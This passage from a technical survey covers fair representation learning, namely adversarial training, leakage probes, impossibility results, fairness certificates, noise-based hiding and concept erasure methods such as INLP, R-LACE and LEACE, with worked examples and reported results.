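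A fairness penalty can also make results worse for a group that nobody was measuring. In the X-ray experiment, one penalty equalised the average losses of male and female patients and narrowed the test gap between them from 0.047 to 0.028. But differences between age groups grew for the condition where that gap had narrowed most. Developers can look for this by measuring gaps for other attributes and combinations of them, and can add the worst-affected groups to the constraint. However, the number of combinations grows quickly. Three attributes with two values each define eight groups and ten define 1,024, many of which will have too few members to support either a penalty or a reliable check.

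## Training an encoder to hide the protected attribute, and testing whether it is hidden

A penalty on decisions does not constrain a head that someone else trains later. To hide the protected attribute S from every possible head, the developer has to change the encoder and then test whether S is hidden.

### Matching the groups on prototypes

Zemel and colleagues were among the first to try this. Their network gives each person a probability of being assigned to each of a set of prototypes, which are points in the same space as the applicants' features. The closer a person is to a prototype, the higher the probability. Training minimises a weighted sum of the classification loss, the error in reconstructing people's features from the prototypes, and the fairness term, which adds up the differences between the two groups' average probabilities for each prototype. Penalising the reconstruction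 error keeps information in Z that other tasks may need.

A person's score is the average of the prototypes' scores, weighted by that person's assignment probabilities. Two groups with the same average assignments therefore have the same mean score, whatever scores a bank gives the prototypes. On US census data with gender as the protected attribute, the average assignments of men and women in the test set differed by at most 0.0027 on any prototype. If there were ten prototypes and the bank received only one per person, drawn at random according to the assignment probabilities, no decision rule could have a parity gap above 10 × 0.0027 / 2 = 0.0135.

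The protection is much weaker if the bank receives the probabilities themselves. Suppose there are two prototypes. Half of group A has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the other half has 0.1 and 0.9, and everyone in group B has 0.5 and 0.5. The group averages match, so the fairness term is zero, but anyone who sees the probabilities can tell the groups apart without error.

### Training against an adversary

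An adversary, the extra network that predicts S from Z, can learn to detect patterns like this one. Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, brought the idea to fairness research. The developer trains an encoder f, a head g and an adversary a together. Each training step goes as follows:

1. The encoder turns a batch of applicants into representations.
2. The head predicts the label Y from each representation, and the adversary predicts S.
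3. The adversary's weights move in the direction that reduces its own loss.
4. The head's weights move in the direction that reduces the classification loss.
5. The encoder's weights move in the direction that reduces the classification loss and *increases* the adversary's loss.

As a formula, training looks for

min over f and g, max over a, of: classification loss(g(f(X)), Y) − λ × adversary's loss(a(f(X)), S).

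The adversary's loss has a minus sign, so the adversary maximises the expression by predicting S well, and the encoder minimises it by making S hard to predict. Many implementations put a gradient reversal layer between the encoder and the adversary. This layer passes Z forward unchanged but multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass, so a single ordinary training step updates all three networks.

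If the two groups are of equal size, an adversary that has learned nothing gives everyone a probability of 0.5 of belonging to either group, and its cross-entropy loss is log 2, or about 0.69. The encoder can push the loss higher for a while by making the adversary confidently wrong. But an adversary that is wrong about most people can become right about most of them by reversing its predictions, so the two networks can keep adjusting to each other without converging. *Differential Adjusted Parity for Learning Fair Representations* (Sahyouni, Vowels and colleagues, 2025) describes adversarial training as unstable and demanding to tune. Madras and colleagues left open which loss the adversary should use, and thought that an answer could make training more stable.

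### Showing the adversary only the decision

*Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell, 2018) trains an adversary to predict a protected variable, such as gender or zip code, from the classifier's output. In the loan example, the adversary could predict A for everyone accepted and B for everyone rejected. The network can make this strategy ineffective by equalising the selection rates, even if Z still encodes each applicant's group.

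If the adversary also receives the true label, it can improve its predictions only by using differences among people with the same label, so training the network to defeat it pushes the network towards equalized odds.

Hiding the protected attribute from an adversary that receives the hidden layer is much harder, because the adversary gets many numbers per person instead of one and can use patterns that the current head ignores. The encoder has to remove these patterns too. This can also remove information about the task, but it leaves less information about the protected attribute for a new head to use.

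### Variational, contrastive and distance-based methods

A variational encoder computes a mean and a spread for each person and draws Z at random from the distribution they define. During training, a second network, the decoder, reconstructs the person's features from Z. In the fair versions, the decoder also receives S, so Z doesn't need to contain S, but it still can. *Invariant Representations from Adversarially Censored Autoencoders* (2018) therefore adds an adversary, while other versions penalise differences between the groups' distributions of Z.

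Contrastive methods aim to limit the mutual information between Z and S, written I(Z;S). This measures how much knowing Z reduces uncertainty about S, and it is zero only if the two are independent. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* proves that mutual information limits the parity gap of any decision rule based on Z. For two groups of equal size, a standard inequality shows that the gap is at most √(2 × I(Z;S)). Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.10 this way requires mutual information of 0.005 or less, compared with 0.69 if Z fully revealed the group. Such a small quantity is difficult to estimate from data, and *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that limits of this kind are usually too loose to be practical.

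*Learning Fair Representations via an Adversarial Framework* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2019) replaces the adversary with a critic that estimates the Wasserstein distance between the groups, which is the average distance one would have to move one group's representations to match the other's. A small distance guarantees similar mean scores under any classifier whose score changes gradually with Z, but it does not guarantee similar decisions. If everyone in A has a score of 0.505 and everyone in B has a score of 0.495, the distance between the scores is 0.01, but a threshold of 0.5 accepts everyone in A and nobody in B.

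Feng and colleagues also used a linear critic, which detects only differences between the groups' mean representations. It would measure a distance of zero in the prototype example above, where the groups have equal means but are perfectly distinguishable. Their claim that no classifier could then predict the attribute better than chance would require a more flexible critic.

### The leakage test

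To test what an encoder's output still reveals about S, the developer freezes the encoder, computes Z for a set of people, and trains new probes to predict S from Z. The developer should use several kinds of probe, such as logistic regression, decision trees and neural networks, and score them on people who were not in the training data. The best score gives a lower bound on the leakage, because a better probe might find more.

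Any decision is also a guess about group membership, so a probe's score proves that a parity gap of twice the score minus 1 is possible. A score of 56 percent means a gap of 0.12 is possible, and a score of 60 percent means a gap of 0.20 is.

These conversions use balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies in the two groups. Ordinary accuracy can mislead when group sizes differ. If one group makes up 90 percent of the data, always guessing that group is 90 percent accurate. Balanced accuracy well below 50 percent also shows leakage, because reversing the answers gives a score above 50 percent.

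Tests for leakage should include the prediction head as a probe. Sahyouni and colleagues trained an encoder without an adversary on census data, then trained one random forest to predict gender from its representations and another to predict income. In one setting, the gender probe had a balanced accuracy of 59.3 percent. The income predictions had a parity gap of 0.244, so using them to guess gender would have given a balanced accuracy of 62.2 percent. A developer who looked only at the gender probe would have underestimated the leakage, although the difference may be due to chance, since both figures are medians over five runs and the probe's score varied by several points.

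Some leakage is unavoidable if the groups have different base rates. Suppose 50 percent of loan applicants in group A and 20 percent in group B are qualified, and Z records only whether an applicant is qualified. A probe that guesses A for qualified applicants and B for unqualified ones correctly classifies 50 percent of A and 80 percent of B, for a balanced accuracy of 65 percent. To find out whether Z reveals more about group membership than the label does, the developer can train and test the probes on data in which both groups have the same share of each label.

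### The adversary at chance, a fresh probe above it

Elazar and Goldberg (2018) used this test in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* to check whether adversarial training had worked. They trained encoders on Twitter messages to predict either the sentiment of a message or whether it mentioned another user. The protected attributes were the writer's gender, age, and race, which was inferred from dialect. They balanced the data so that neither task was correlated with any attribute, so an encoder could do either task well without encoding the attributes.

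During training, the adversary's accuracy fell to around 50 percent in every case. The encoder was then frozen, and a new probe was trained with the same architecture as the adversary.

| Task and protected attribute | Probe accuracy without adversarial training (%) | Probe accuracy after adversarial training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, race | 64.5 | 56.0 |
| Mention, race | 71.5 | 63.1 |
| Mention, gender | 60.1 | 58.5 |
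| Mention, age | 59.4 | 57.3 |

Adversarial training removed some of the information, but less than the adversary's score suggested. In the sentiment and race experiment, the adversary scored 49.0 percent and the new probe scored 56.0 percent on the same 10,000 messages. The standard error for that many messages is about half a point, so chance does not explain the difference. The probe scored even higher, 59.7 percent, on messages not used in adversarial training.

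A likely explanation is that the adversary trains on the output of an encoder that keeps changing. The encoder only has to prevent the current adversary from predicting the protected attribute, while a new probe can train for as long as necessary on a fixed representation. Overfitting does not explain the result. If the encoder had hidden the attribute only in its training messages, probes should have failed on those messages, but they scored between 58.1 and 64.3 percent.

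Elazar and Goldberg found rarer words in the messages whose writers the probes consistently classified correctly than in those on which the probes disagreed. A rare word appears in few training batches, so the encoder has few chances to learn to hide what the word reveals about the writer. Most of the leakage, however, came from the layer that combines the words into a single vector rather than from the vectors for individual words.

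They also tried to strengthen the adversary. Larger adversaries helped on some tasks but not on sentiment and race. Using five adversaries at once reduced leakage on that task from 56.0 to 54.8 percent, but with ten, the network could not learn its main task. When they skewed the data so that sentiment and race were correlated, leakage after ordinary adversarial training was 60.6 percent. Larger adversaries raised it to between 63.8 and 69.4 percent, and five adversaries reduced it only to 58.6 percent.

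*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (2022) stabilises the training of the encoder against an adversary. It takes a similar view of the method's main weakness, warning that an encoder trained against a weak adversary may not hide the protected attribute from a strong one.

### Eight methods under automated probing

Elazar and Goldberg tested one method with one type of probe. Cerrato and colleagues used an automated search that covered eight methods and six datasets. The software chose the type of model, prepared the data and tuned the settings, so the researchers were not tempted to stop at a probe that happened to fail.

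The datasets covered criminal defendants, bank customers, credit applicants, and three versions of US census records. Two of the census versions, from Alaska and Hawaii, were meant to be hard. In both, automated probes predicted race from the raw features much better than linear models did, so the encoder had to hide a complicated pattern.

For each method and dataset, Cerrato and colleagues split the data in 15 ways and tuned the network separately for each split. Tuning accounts for most of the 225,000 model fits. They then trained the tuned network at 11 settings of the fairness weight, from zero to the maximum, and probed the last hidden layer. Probing required another 110,000 fits.

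| Method | How it hides S | Type of representation | Probe results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary with gradient reversal | Defeats a network that predicts S | Deterministic, continuous | Well above chance at many or all weights |
| Deep Domain Confusion | Penalises differences between the groups' distributions | Deterministic, continuous | Well above chance at many or all weights |
| Fair normalising flow | Moves S into one variable, then sets it to zero | Deterministic, continuous | Well above chance at many or all weights |
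| Prototypes (Zemel and colleagues) | Equalises average assignments | Deterministic, continuous in the software used | Well above chance at many or all weights |
| Variational Fair Autoencoder | Random draws, plus a penalty on group differences | Random | Near chance at high weights |
| Independent Conditional Variational Autoencoder | Random draws, plus a penalty on mutual information | Random | Near chance at high weights |
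| BinaryMI | Random on/off units, plus a penalty on mutual information | Random and quantized | Near chance at high weights |
| BinaryMI without randomness | Rounded units, plus the same penalty | Deterministic, quantized | Near chance at high weights |

A quantized representation can take only a limited set of values, so people whose representations would otherwise differ slightly can end up with the same one. The network in the last row uses no randomness, so rounding alone was apparently enough to bring the probes close to chance.

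The prototype result does not contradict Zemel and colleagues' own figures, because the software Cerrato and colleagues used returned the same continuous values for a person every time instead of drawing a single prototype. As in the example with two prototypes, a probe can still use the rest of the distribution when the groups' averages match.

On most datasets, all eight methods achieved similar combinations of accuracy and fairness in their decisions. On the data about criminal defendants, the adversarial method produced fair decisions although its representations still revealed ethnicity. A developer who measured only the decisions would not have known that the representations were unsafe to share.

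The comparison is limited because the researchers tuned each network for its main task with the fairness weight at zero, then kept those settings when they raised the weight. Adversarial training is sensitive to its settings, so tuning them to hide the protected attribute as well might have reduced the leakage.

### Does a one-to-one network have to leak?

Cerrato and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason for the leakage. A layer of a neural network multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant, and passes each resulting number through an activation function:

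Z = σ(A × X + b).

Some common activation functions, including the sigmoid and tanh, are one-to-one, meaning different inputs give different outputs. If σ has this property and the network uses no randomness, then by their theorem I(Z;S) = I(X;S) at every layer. The representation contains exactly as much information about the protected attribute as the original features, however long the developer trains the encoder.

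If no two applicants with different features have the same Z, someone who has Z could in principle work out X and then guess S from it, so Z cannot reveal less about S than X does. Computing Z from X cannot add information about S either, so Z and X reveal the same amount.

But this argument holds only if the whole layer is one-to-one, and the theorem includes no condition on the weight matrix A. If every weight is zero, all applicants get the same Z, so Z contains no information about them. More realistically, if the layer gives neighbourhood a weight of zero, any two applicants who differ only in neighbourhood get the same Z. The theorem is therefore false as stated, but requiring A to make the layer one-to-one would fix it.

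The repaired theorem still covers many real networks, because training seldom makes a weight exactly zero. Suppose a layer computes Z = income + 0.001 × neighbourhood, where income is in whole thousands and neighbourhood is 0 or 1. An applicant with an income of 40 gets either 40 or 40.001, so Z reveals the neighbourhood with certainty. In general, for any finite set of different applicants, almost any choice of weights gives each applicant a different value of Z.

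However, information can be present in Z and still be very hard to extract. In that example, a probe would have to pick up differences in the third decimal place, and rounding Z to the nearest whole number would remove the neighbourhood completely. Cerrato and colleagues acknowledge that classifiers may struggle when an encoder moves people from different groups close together, and that computers store numbers with limited precision. The theorem therefore does not predict how well any actual probe will do. In Elazar and Goldberg's experiments, adversarial training did make the probes less accurate.

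Another result suggests that one-to-one layers are not the main cause of leakage. ReLU, a popular activation function, turns every negative number into zero, so different inputs can produce the same output and the theorem does not apply. When Cerrato and colleagues trained the adversarial method with ReLU, probes still recovered the protected attribute. Their experiments are better evidence than the theorem is for the claim that continuous, deterministic encoders tend to leak.

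### No guarantee for an unknown population

Even an encoder that passes every test can fail when it is used on a different population. Lechner, Ben-David and colleagues (2021) prove in *Impossibility results for fair representations* that no useful representation can guarantee demographic parity for every possible population.

Suppose a representation records only whether an applicant has a stable income, and that stable incomes are equally common in groups A and B. No decision based on this representation can have a parity gap across all applicants. But at one branch of the bank, every applicant from A has a stable income and no applicant from B does. If that branch accepts applicants with stable incomes and rejects the rest, its parity gap is 1, the largest possible.

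The proof generalises this example. If a classifier accepts some people and rejects others, there must be someone it accepts in one group and someone it rejects in the other, so a population made up only of people like these two gives a gap of 1. Only representations that give everyone the same value avoid this.

Equalized odds is harder to guarantee, even if the population stays the same. Suppose a credit bureau wants one representation that allows perfect predictions of both loan repayment and insurance claims. A malicious bank could use the insurance classifier to decide on loans. Lechner and colleagues show that if every classifier built on the representation must satisfy equalized odds for both tasks, then each task must have the same base rate in both groups, except in trivial cases such as two tasks whose labels are identical or exactly opposite.

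Lechner and colleagues explain that these results do not contradict the earlier successes, because those methods had access to the population on which researchers measured fairness. The disagreement is about how often developers will have such access. Lechner and colleagues think they rarely will, since the people who apply for a loan vary with the branch, the date and the amount on offer.

One of their illustrations overstates the problem. It describes a representation designed on 10,000 people from one group and 20,000 from the other, which a bank branch then uses for 80 and 37 applicants. Demographic parity compares the selection rate within one group to the rate within the other, so a change in the groups' relative size does not affect it, though a change in the kind of people who apply from each group can.

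The proof also relies on extreme populations, and a limited change in the population weakens the guarantee by only a limited amount. Suppose a certificate guarantees a parity gap of at most 0.10, and the share of each group that falls in any given set of representations shifts by at most 0.05. Each group's selection rate can then move by at most 0.05, so the gap cannot exceed 0.20. A producer who can bound the shift can still offer a useful guarantee, but has to justify that bound from knowledge of the applicants.

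### Certificates and what they assume

For a fixed population, it is possible to certify an upper bound on the parity gap of any classifier that uses the representation. FARE does this by allowing only a finite number of representations, or cells. Suppose three cells contain 50, 30 and 20 percent of group A and 40, 35 and 25 percent of group B. The differences are 10, 5 and 5 points, and half their sum is 10, so no decision based only on the cells can have a parity gap above 10 points. The producer can compute this bound by counting, without training a probe. The certificate then adds a margin to the bound because the sample may not match the population.

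FARE therefore assumes that future applicants come from the same population as the sample, but it assumes nothing about an attacker's skill. Its certificates are imprecise, and Luo and colleagues found that they were often several times larger than the gap the user wanted to guarantee.

Fair Normalizing Flows, another certified method, trains a separate reversible encoder for each group so that the two groups' representations overlap. According to *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (Sinigaglia, Ceccon and colleagues, 2025), it can limit the unfairness of any later classifier, but it requires each applicant's group as an input when computing Z. Although each encoder is one-to-one, Z can still hide the group because an applicant from A and an applicant from B can receive the same representation. The theorem about one-to-one layers does not apply here because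 it assumes one encoder for everybody. The guarantee depends on estimating accurately how the groups' representations are distributed, which Sinigaglia and colleagues consider extremely hard in general.

Luo and colleagues' method, FRG, lets the user choose the largest acceptable parity gap, ε, and the acceptable risk of exceeding it, δ. It sets aside part of the data and trains an encoder on the rest. It then trains a new adversary on the frozen encoder and measures the parity gap of the adversary's predictions on the reserved data. If the upper end of a confidence interval for that gap is below ε, FRG returns the encoder. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution and does not retry on the same reserved data, because repeated attempts would eventually let an unfair encoder pass by luck.

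Suppose the reserved data contain 1,000 people from each group, and the adversary guesses A for 52 percent of group A and 47 percent of group B. The measured gap is 0.05. With δ = 0.1, the upper end of the interval is about 0.087, so the encoder passes if ε is 0.10 and fails if it is 0.08. With only 100 people from each group, the upper end would be about 0.17, and the encoder would fail at either value of ε.

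Luo and colleagues compared FRG with six other methods on two census datasets and one health dataset, training each method on 20 random samples. FRG kept the gap below ε at least 90 percent of the time, as its guarantee requires, and found a solution at least 90 percent of the time. FARE also stayed within the limit, but its predictions tended to be less accurate. Most of the others, including Madras and colleagues' adversarial method, exceeded the limit more than 10 percent of the time, especially when the task was to predict the protected attribute itself. Twenty samples are not many for checking a 10 percent risk, because even a method with no failures in 20 attempts could have a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent.

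FRG's guarantee assumes that all the data, including data from future applicants, are drawn independently from one population, and that the sample is large enough for the confidence interval to be accurate. It also assumes the best possible adversary, but in practice FRG trains an ordinary neural network. The confidence interval accounts for sampling error but not for a weak adversary. Elazar and Goldberg's results show that weak adversaries are a serious concern during adversarial training, although FRG reduces the risk by training its final adversary on a fixed encoder.

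### Hiding the attribute in noise

Cerrato and colleagues' results favour encoders that use randomness, and a more recent design, *FairNVT* (Tang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), adds it deliberately. Tang, Hosseini and colleagues leave a large pretrained image network unchanged and train two small add-ons, one to produce a vector for the task and the other to produce a vector that captures the protected attribute. They then add random noise to the protected vector, join the noisy vector to the task vector and pass the result to the head. A further penalty reduces the parity gap in the head's decisions.

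In one experiment, the task was to recognise smiling in photographs of celebrities, and gender was the protected attribute. Tang and colleagues trained separate probes to predict gender from different parts of the representation.

| What the probe received | Balanced accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Gender vector without noise | 99.0 |
| Gender vector with noise | 50.2 |
| Task vector alone | 68.6 |
| Task vector joined to the noisy gender vector | 51.7 |
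| The same, with a ten-layer probe | 51.1 |
| The same, with the noise averaged over 5 draws | 62.0 |
| The same, with the noise averaged over 50 draws | 92.3 |

Gender can be predicted from the joined representation with at least 68.6 percent accuracy, because another probe reached that accuracy using only the task vector, which the joined representation contains. An attacker could do the same by ignoring the noisy half. The probe trained on the joined representation scored only 51.7 percent, which would suggest almost no leakage, but this low score is evidently due to the noise. A probe with ten layers did no better. Accuracy of 68.6 percent allows a parity gap of 0.37.

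An attacker who can request the representation of the same photograph many times can learn even more by averaging the draws, recovering gender almost every time. The noise differs from one draw to the next while the gender vector stays the same, so averaging 50 draws leaves about a seventh of the original noise. Tang and colleagues offer no formal guarantee, and any protection from the noise assumes that an attacker sees few draws for each person.

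A producer can meet that condition by drawing the noise once for each person, storing the result and never releasing another version. The same precaution applies to variational encoders. If the producer releases the mean that the encoder computes for each person, instead of a single random draw, the representation is deterministic again and the protection from randomness is lost.

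## Editing the representations of a trained network

Training an encoder to hide the protected attribute takes time and computing power, and a developer who works with someone else's network may have no way to retrain it. Concept erasure leaves the trained network unchanged and inserts a function r between the encoder and the head, so that the head receives r(Z) instead of the encoder's output Z. The aim is to choose r so that r(Z) reveals nothing about S but otherwise stays as close as possible to Z.

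### The gender direction in word embeddings

Early work on erasure dealt with word embeddings, which represent each word as a vector so that words with similar meanings have similar vectors. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016) studied a 300-dimensional embedding trained on Google News articles. The difference between the vectors for "man" and "woman" is about the same as the difference between those for "king" and "queen", so arithmetic on the vectors can complete the analogy "man is to king as woman is to queen". The same arithmetic produces the analogy in the paper's title. A search engine that used these vectors to find computer science students could rank John's web page above Mary's even if the pages differed only in the names.

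Bolukbasi and colleagues found that a few directions capture much of this bias, and that pairs such as "she" and "he" reveal them. If g is a vector of length 1 in the gender direction, w · g measures how far a word's vector w extends in that direction, and

w − (w · g) × g

removes that part. If "she" and "he" differ only along g, "nurse" is then equally close to both. Bolukbasi and colleagues edited only words that are not gendered by definition, so that "father" would keep its association with "man".

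Gonen and Goldberg showed in 2019 that the bias could still be recovered after this edit. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (2022), Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues ran a similar test on another embedding, GloVe. At first, a linear classifier could perfectly separate words with male associations from words with female associations. Removing up to ten gender directions, estimated from ten word pairs, hardly changed the accuracy of new classifiers.

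A likely reason is that a classifier can use any direction along which the two sets of words differ, not just the direction from "he" to "she". Bolukbasi and colleagues had noticed that "receptionist" is much closer to "softball" than to "football", an association between neutral words that probably comes from gender.

### Finding the directions that classifiers use

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), published in 2020, finds the directions by training classifiers:

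1. Train a linear classifier to predict S from the representations. Its score depends only on a person's position along one direction, θ.
2. Remove that direction from every representation, using the same formula as for g. The classifier now gives everyone the same score.
3. Train a new classifier on the edited representations, and repeat until it does no better than always guessing the larger group.

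INLP often needs many rounds. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) shows why with an example of four equally common points, which can represent four loan applicants, each described by two numbers.

| Group | Original | After one round of INLP | Second number set to zero | After LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| A | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
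| B | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| B | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |

The second number minus the first is 1 for everyone in A and −1 for everyone in B, so the best linear classifier uses the direction (−1, 1). After INLP removes this direction, a classifier that guesses A for anyone whose numbers are above 1 is still right about three of the four applicants. A second round removes the only remaining direction and gives everyone (0, 0). Setting the second number to zero would have hidden the group in one step and left the first number unchanged.

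Ravfogel and colleagues' method, R-LACE, looks for such a step directly. It treats erasure as a game between a linear classifier with weights θ and a projection P that may remove only k directions:

min over θ, max over P, of: the sum of loss(sᵢ, θ · P zᵢ).

R-LACE alternates between adjusting θ to predict S better and adjusting the projection P to make that prediction harder. Projections of a fixed rank are hard to search over because the average of two is usually not a projection. R-LACE therefore allows such averages during the search, which makes the problem much easier to solve.

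They tested both methods on representations from BERT, a pretrained language network. The task was predicting professions from online biographies, which Han, Baldwin and Cohn also used. Always guessing the more common gender would be right 53.5 percent of the time. The gap is again the combined gender gap in true positive rates.

| Edit | Gender probe accuracy (%) | Profession accuracy (%) | Gap |
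|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.3 | 79.1 | 0.145 |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.0 | 79.1 | 0.137 |
| INLP, 100 directions | 53.2 | 71.9 | 0.099 |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.5 | 78.9 | 0.109 |
| R-LACE, 100 directions | 52.8 | 77.3 | 0.102 |

R-LACE hid gender from linear classifiers by removing one direction, whereas INLP had to remove about 100 and lowered accuracy at predicting profession by seven points. When Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT against an adversary, new probes still predicted gender with more than 99 percent accuracy, a more extreme form of the failure Elazar and Goldberg had seen.

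### Why equal means defeat linear classifiers

LEACE (least-squares concept erasure) needs no search. Belrose and colleagues call an attribute S linearly guarded when no linear classifier can predict it with a lower loss than a constant guess, for any convex loss, such as cross-entropy. They prove that a binary attribute is linearly guarded exactly when the two groups have the same mean representation.

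Equal means are sufficient when the loss is convex. A linear classifier's score is w · z + b, so if the groups have the same mean representation, they also have the same mean score, m. A convex loss curves upwards, so the average loss over a group's scores is never lower than the loss at their average. Giving everyone in a group the score m therefore cannot raise that group's average loss. A classifier that gives everyone m makes a constant guess, so no linear classifier can beat the best constant guess.

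Equal means are also necessary. Suppose the groups are the same size and their means differ by δ = μ_A − μ_B. The best constant guess is a probability of 0.5 for everyone. Under cross-entropy, raising a person's score slightly from that point lowers the loss at a rate of 0.5 if the person is in A and raises it at the same rate if the person is in B. Adding a small multiple ε of δ · z to every score therefore changes the average loss by about

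½ × (−0.5) × ε δ · μ_A + ½ × 0.5 × ε δ · μ_B = −¼ ε (δ · δ),

which is negative whenever the means differ. A linear classifier can thus always exploit a difference in means.

Many edits equalise the means. LEACE chooses the one that changes the representations least, measured by average squared distance:

r(z) = z − W⁻¹ P W (z − z̄).

Here z̄ is the overall mean and W is a whitening matrix. Most data vary more in some directions than in others, and some directions are correlated, so a plot of the points looks like a tilted oval. Whitening rotates and stretches the oval into a circle, so that every direction has the same spread and no two are correlated. P then picks out the part of each whitened representation that lies along the difference between the group means, W⁻¹ reverses the whitening, and LEACE subtracts the result from the original representation.

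For a binary attribute, with Σ the covariance matrix of the representations, the formula simplifies to

r(z) = z − δ × [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − z̄)] / [δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ].

The edit moves each person's representation along the line that joins the two group means. The distance depends on how strongly the whole representation indicates one group or the other.

In the example with four applicants, the group means are (0, 1) and (0, −1), so δ = (0, 2). The first number has variance 1, the second has variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The fraction is therefore half the second number minus half the first, and LEACE subtracts twice that from the second number. Applicants (1, 2) and (1, 0) both become (1, 1).

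Setting the second number to zero also equalises the means, but it moves the applicants by an average squared distance of 2, compared with 1 for LEACE. The first number partly predicts the second, and whitening lets LEACE keep the predicted part, which is uncorrelated with the group. INLP and R-LACE use orthogonal projection, which ignores the correlation between the two numbers.

After LEACE was applied to BERT's representations of the biographies, logistic regression could predict gender from them no better than chance. Profession accuracy fell from 79.3 to 77.3 percent, and the gap in true positive rates fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when Belrose and colleagues refitted the classification head to the edited representations, accuracy rose to 78.1 percent and the gap rose to 0.158.

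One likely reason is that LEACE equalises the mean representations of men and women overall, but not within each profession. Men and women are unevenly distributed across professions, so if their overall means match and the representation still distinguishes professions, their means will generally differ within some professions. A refitted head can learn to use those differences.

### What linear guardedness leaves open

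Linear guardedness gives both groups the same mean score under any linear classifier. As with a penalty on mean scores, a lender who applies a threshold to those scores can still accept the two groups at very different rates. The theorem covers convex losses, which do not include a count of accepted applicants.

After R-LACE had reduced linear classifiers to chance accuracy on the GloVe vectors, a nonlinear classifier, a neural network with one hidden layer, still predicted the words' gender associations with more than 90 percent accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore advise passing the edited representations only to linear classifiers, such as the last layer of a network.

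Where a developer edits the network matters because the layers after the edit act as a nonlinear head and can make the protected attribute linearly detectable again. Belrose and colleagues address this with "concept scrubbing", which applies LEACE at every layer. They edit the first layer's representations, run them through the next layer, fit a new projection there, and continue to the last layer. They also wonder whether a network trained under such constraints would learn to encode protected attributes in completely nonlinear ways.

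Probably no method can stop every nonlinear classifier from recovering a protected attribute without destroying useful information, unless the process that generated the data is known in detail. In the worst case, the representation could contain the attribute in encrypted form, so that even detecting it would be infeasible. Still, methods from 2025 and 2026 come close to hiding gender from the nonlinear probes researchers have tried.

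### Removing nonlinear traces

One extension of LEACE computes many nonlinear features of Z and equalises their group means. *KINDER* (Mogharabin, Kaplan and colleagues, 2026) passes each representation through randomly chosen cosine functions, averages the results for each group, and projects out the directions in which the averages differ. Two groups with the same mean but different spreads usually have different average cosines, so this edit can remove differences that LEACE misses.

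The table shows the results on the biographies and on predicting the sentiment of tweets, where dialect is again the protected attribute. Gaps are in percentage points, and the "worst gap" is the largest gap for any single profession or sentiment.

| Edit | Biographies: accuracy (%) | Worst gap | Combined gap | Tweets: accuracy (%) | Worst gap | Combined gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.9 | 47.3 | 16.2 | 80.1 | 25.6 | 17.5 |
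| INLP | 80.7 | 45.5 | 14.9 | 79.8 | 25.3 | 17.9 |
| R-LACE | 79.8 | 46.8 | 14.8 | 79.1 | 23.9 | 16.9 |
| LEACE | 80.7 | 45.2 | 14.5 | 79.9 | 26.3 | 18.6 |
| KINDER | 81.9 | 41.5 | 15.2 | 79.2 | 16.7 | 14.1 |

KINDER did much better than the linear methods on the tweets, where LEACE slightly widened the gap. On the biographies, KINDER had the smallest worst gap, but each of the three linear methods had a smaller combined gap. KINDER's higher accuracy on the biographies may come partly from the cosine features, which let a linear head fit nonlinear patterns.

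Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, object to earlier methods that erase linearly in a space of nonlinear features. Such an edit prevents only classifiers that are linear in those features from recovering the erased attribute, and one that combines them nonlinearly may still succeed. The objection also applies to the simplest version of KINDER. More elaborate versions also equalise covariances and other statistics, but their guarantee covers only the statistics the developer chose.

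Akbari and colleagues' method, Obliviator, minimises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) between the edited representation and S. With a suitable choice of features, HSIC is zero only if the two are independent. Obliviator trains a series of small encoders, each editing the output of the one before. Each encoder reduces dependence on S while preserving dependence on the original representation, the previous output and, if available, the task label. Between encoders, another step makes task information easier to detect without making S easier to detect. The method works gradually because a single optimisation with competing goals tends to discard weak but useful signals.

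*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (Saillenfest and Lemberger, 2025) introduces LEOPARD, which removes directions with a projection, as the linear methods do, but chooses them by comparing the groups' whole distributions. It adds the average similarity between pairs of people within A to the same average for B, then subtracts twice the average for pairs with one person from each group. With the similarity function LEOPARD uses, the result is zero only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD works best on representations that LEACE has already edited, because the distribution measure does not force the means to match exactly.

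The developer chooses how many dimensions to keep. On the biographies, keeping 250 dimensions reduced the gap in true positive rates from 0.156 to 0.106 and profession accuracy from 79.5 to 70.1 percent. Keeping only 50 reduced the gap to 0.082, but accuracy fell to 54.1 percent. On tweets, LEOPARD had to remove most dimensions to hide dialect, because a projection that removes a nonlinear trace also removes everything else in the same directions. With 15 dimensions left, probes identified dialect with 57.2 percent accuracy, and sentiment accuracy was 70.2 percent. Two older nonlinear methods, FaRM and KRaM, did better on both measures, with 53.7 percent for dialect and 73.9 percent for sentiment.

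Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train a second encoder on the frozen network's representations, together with a decoder that tries to reconstruct each original representation. As in the variational methods, the decoder receives S separately. Training minimises

reconstruction error + λ × HSIC(new representation, S).

The reconstruction error penalises discarding information other than S, and the HSIC term penalises keeping information about S. The developer can also use the decoder to convert a representation from one group to the other by giving it a different value of S.

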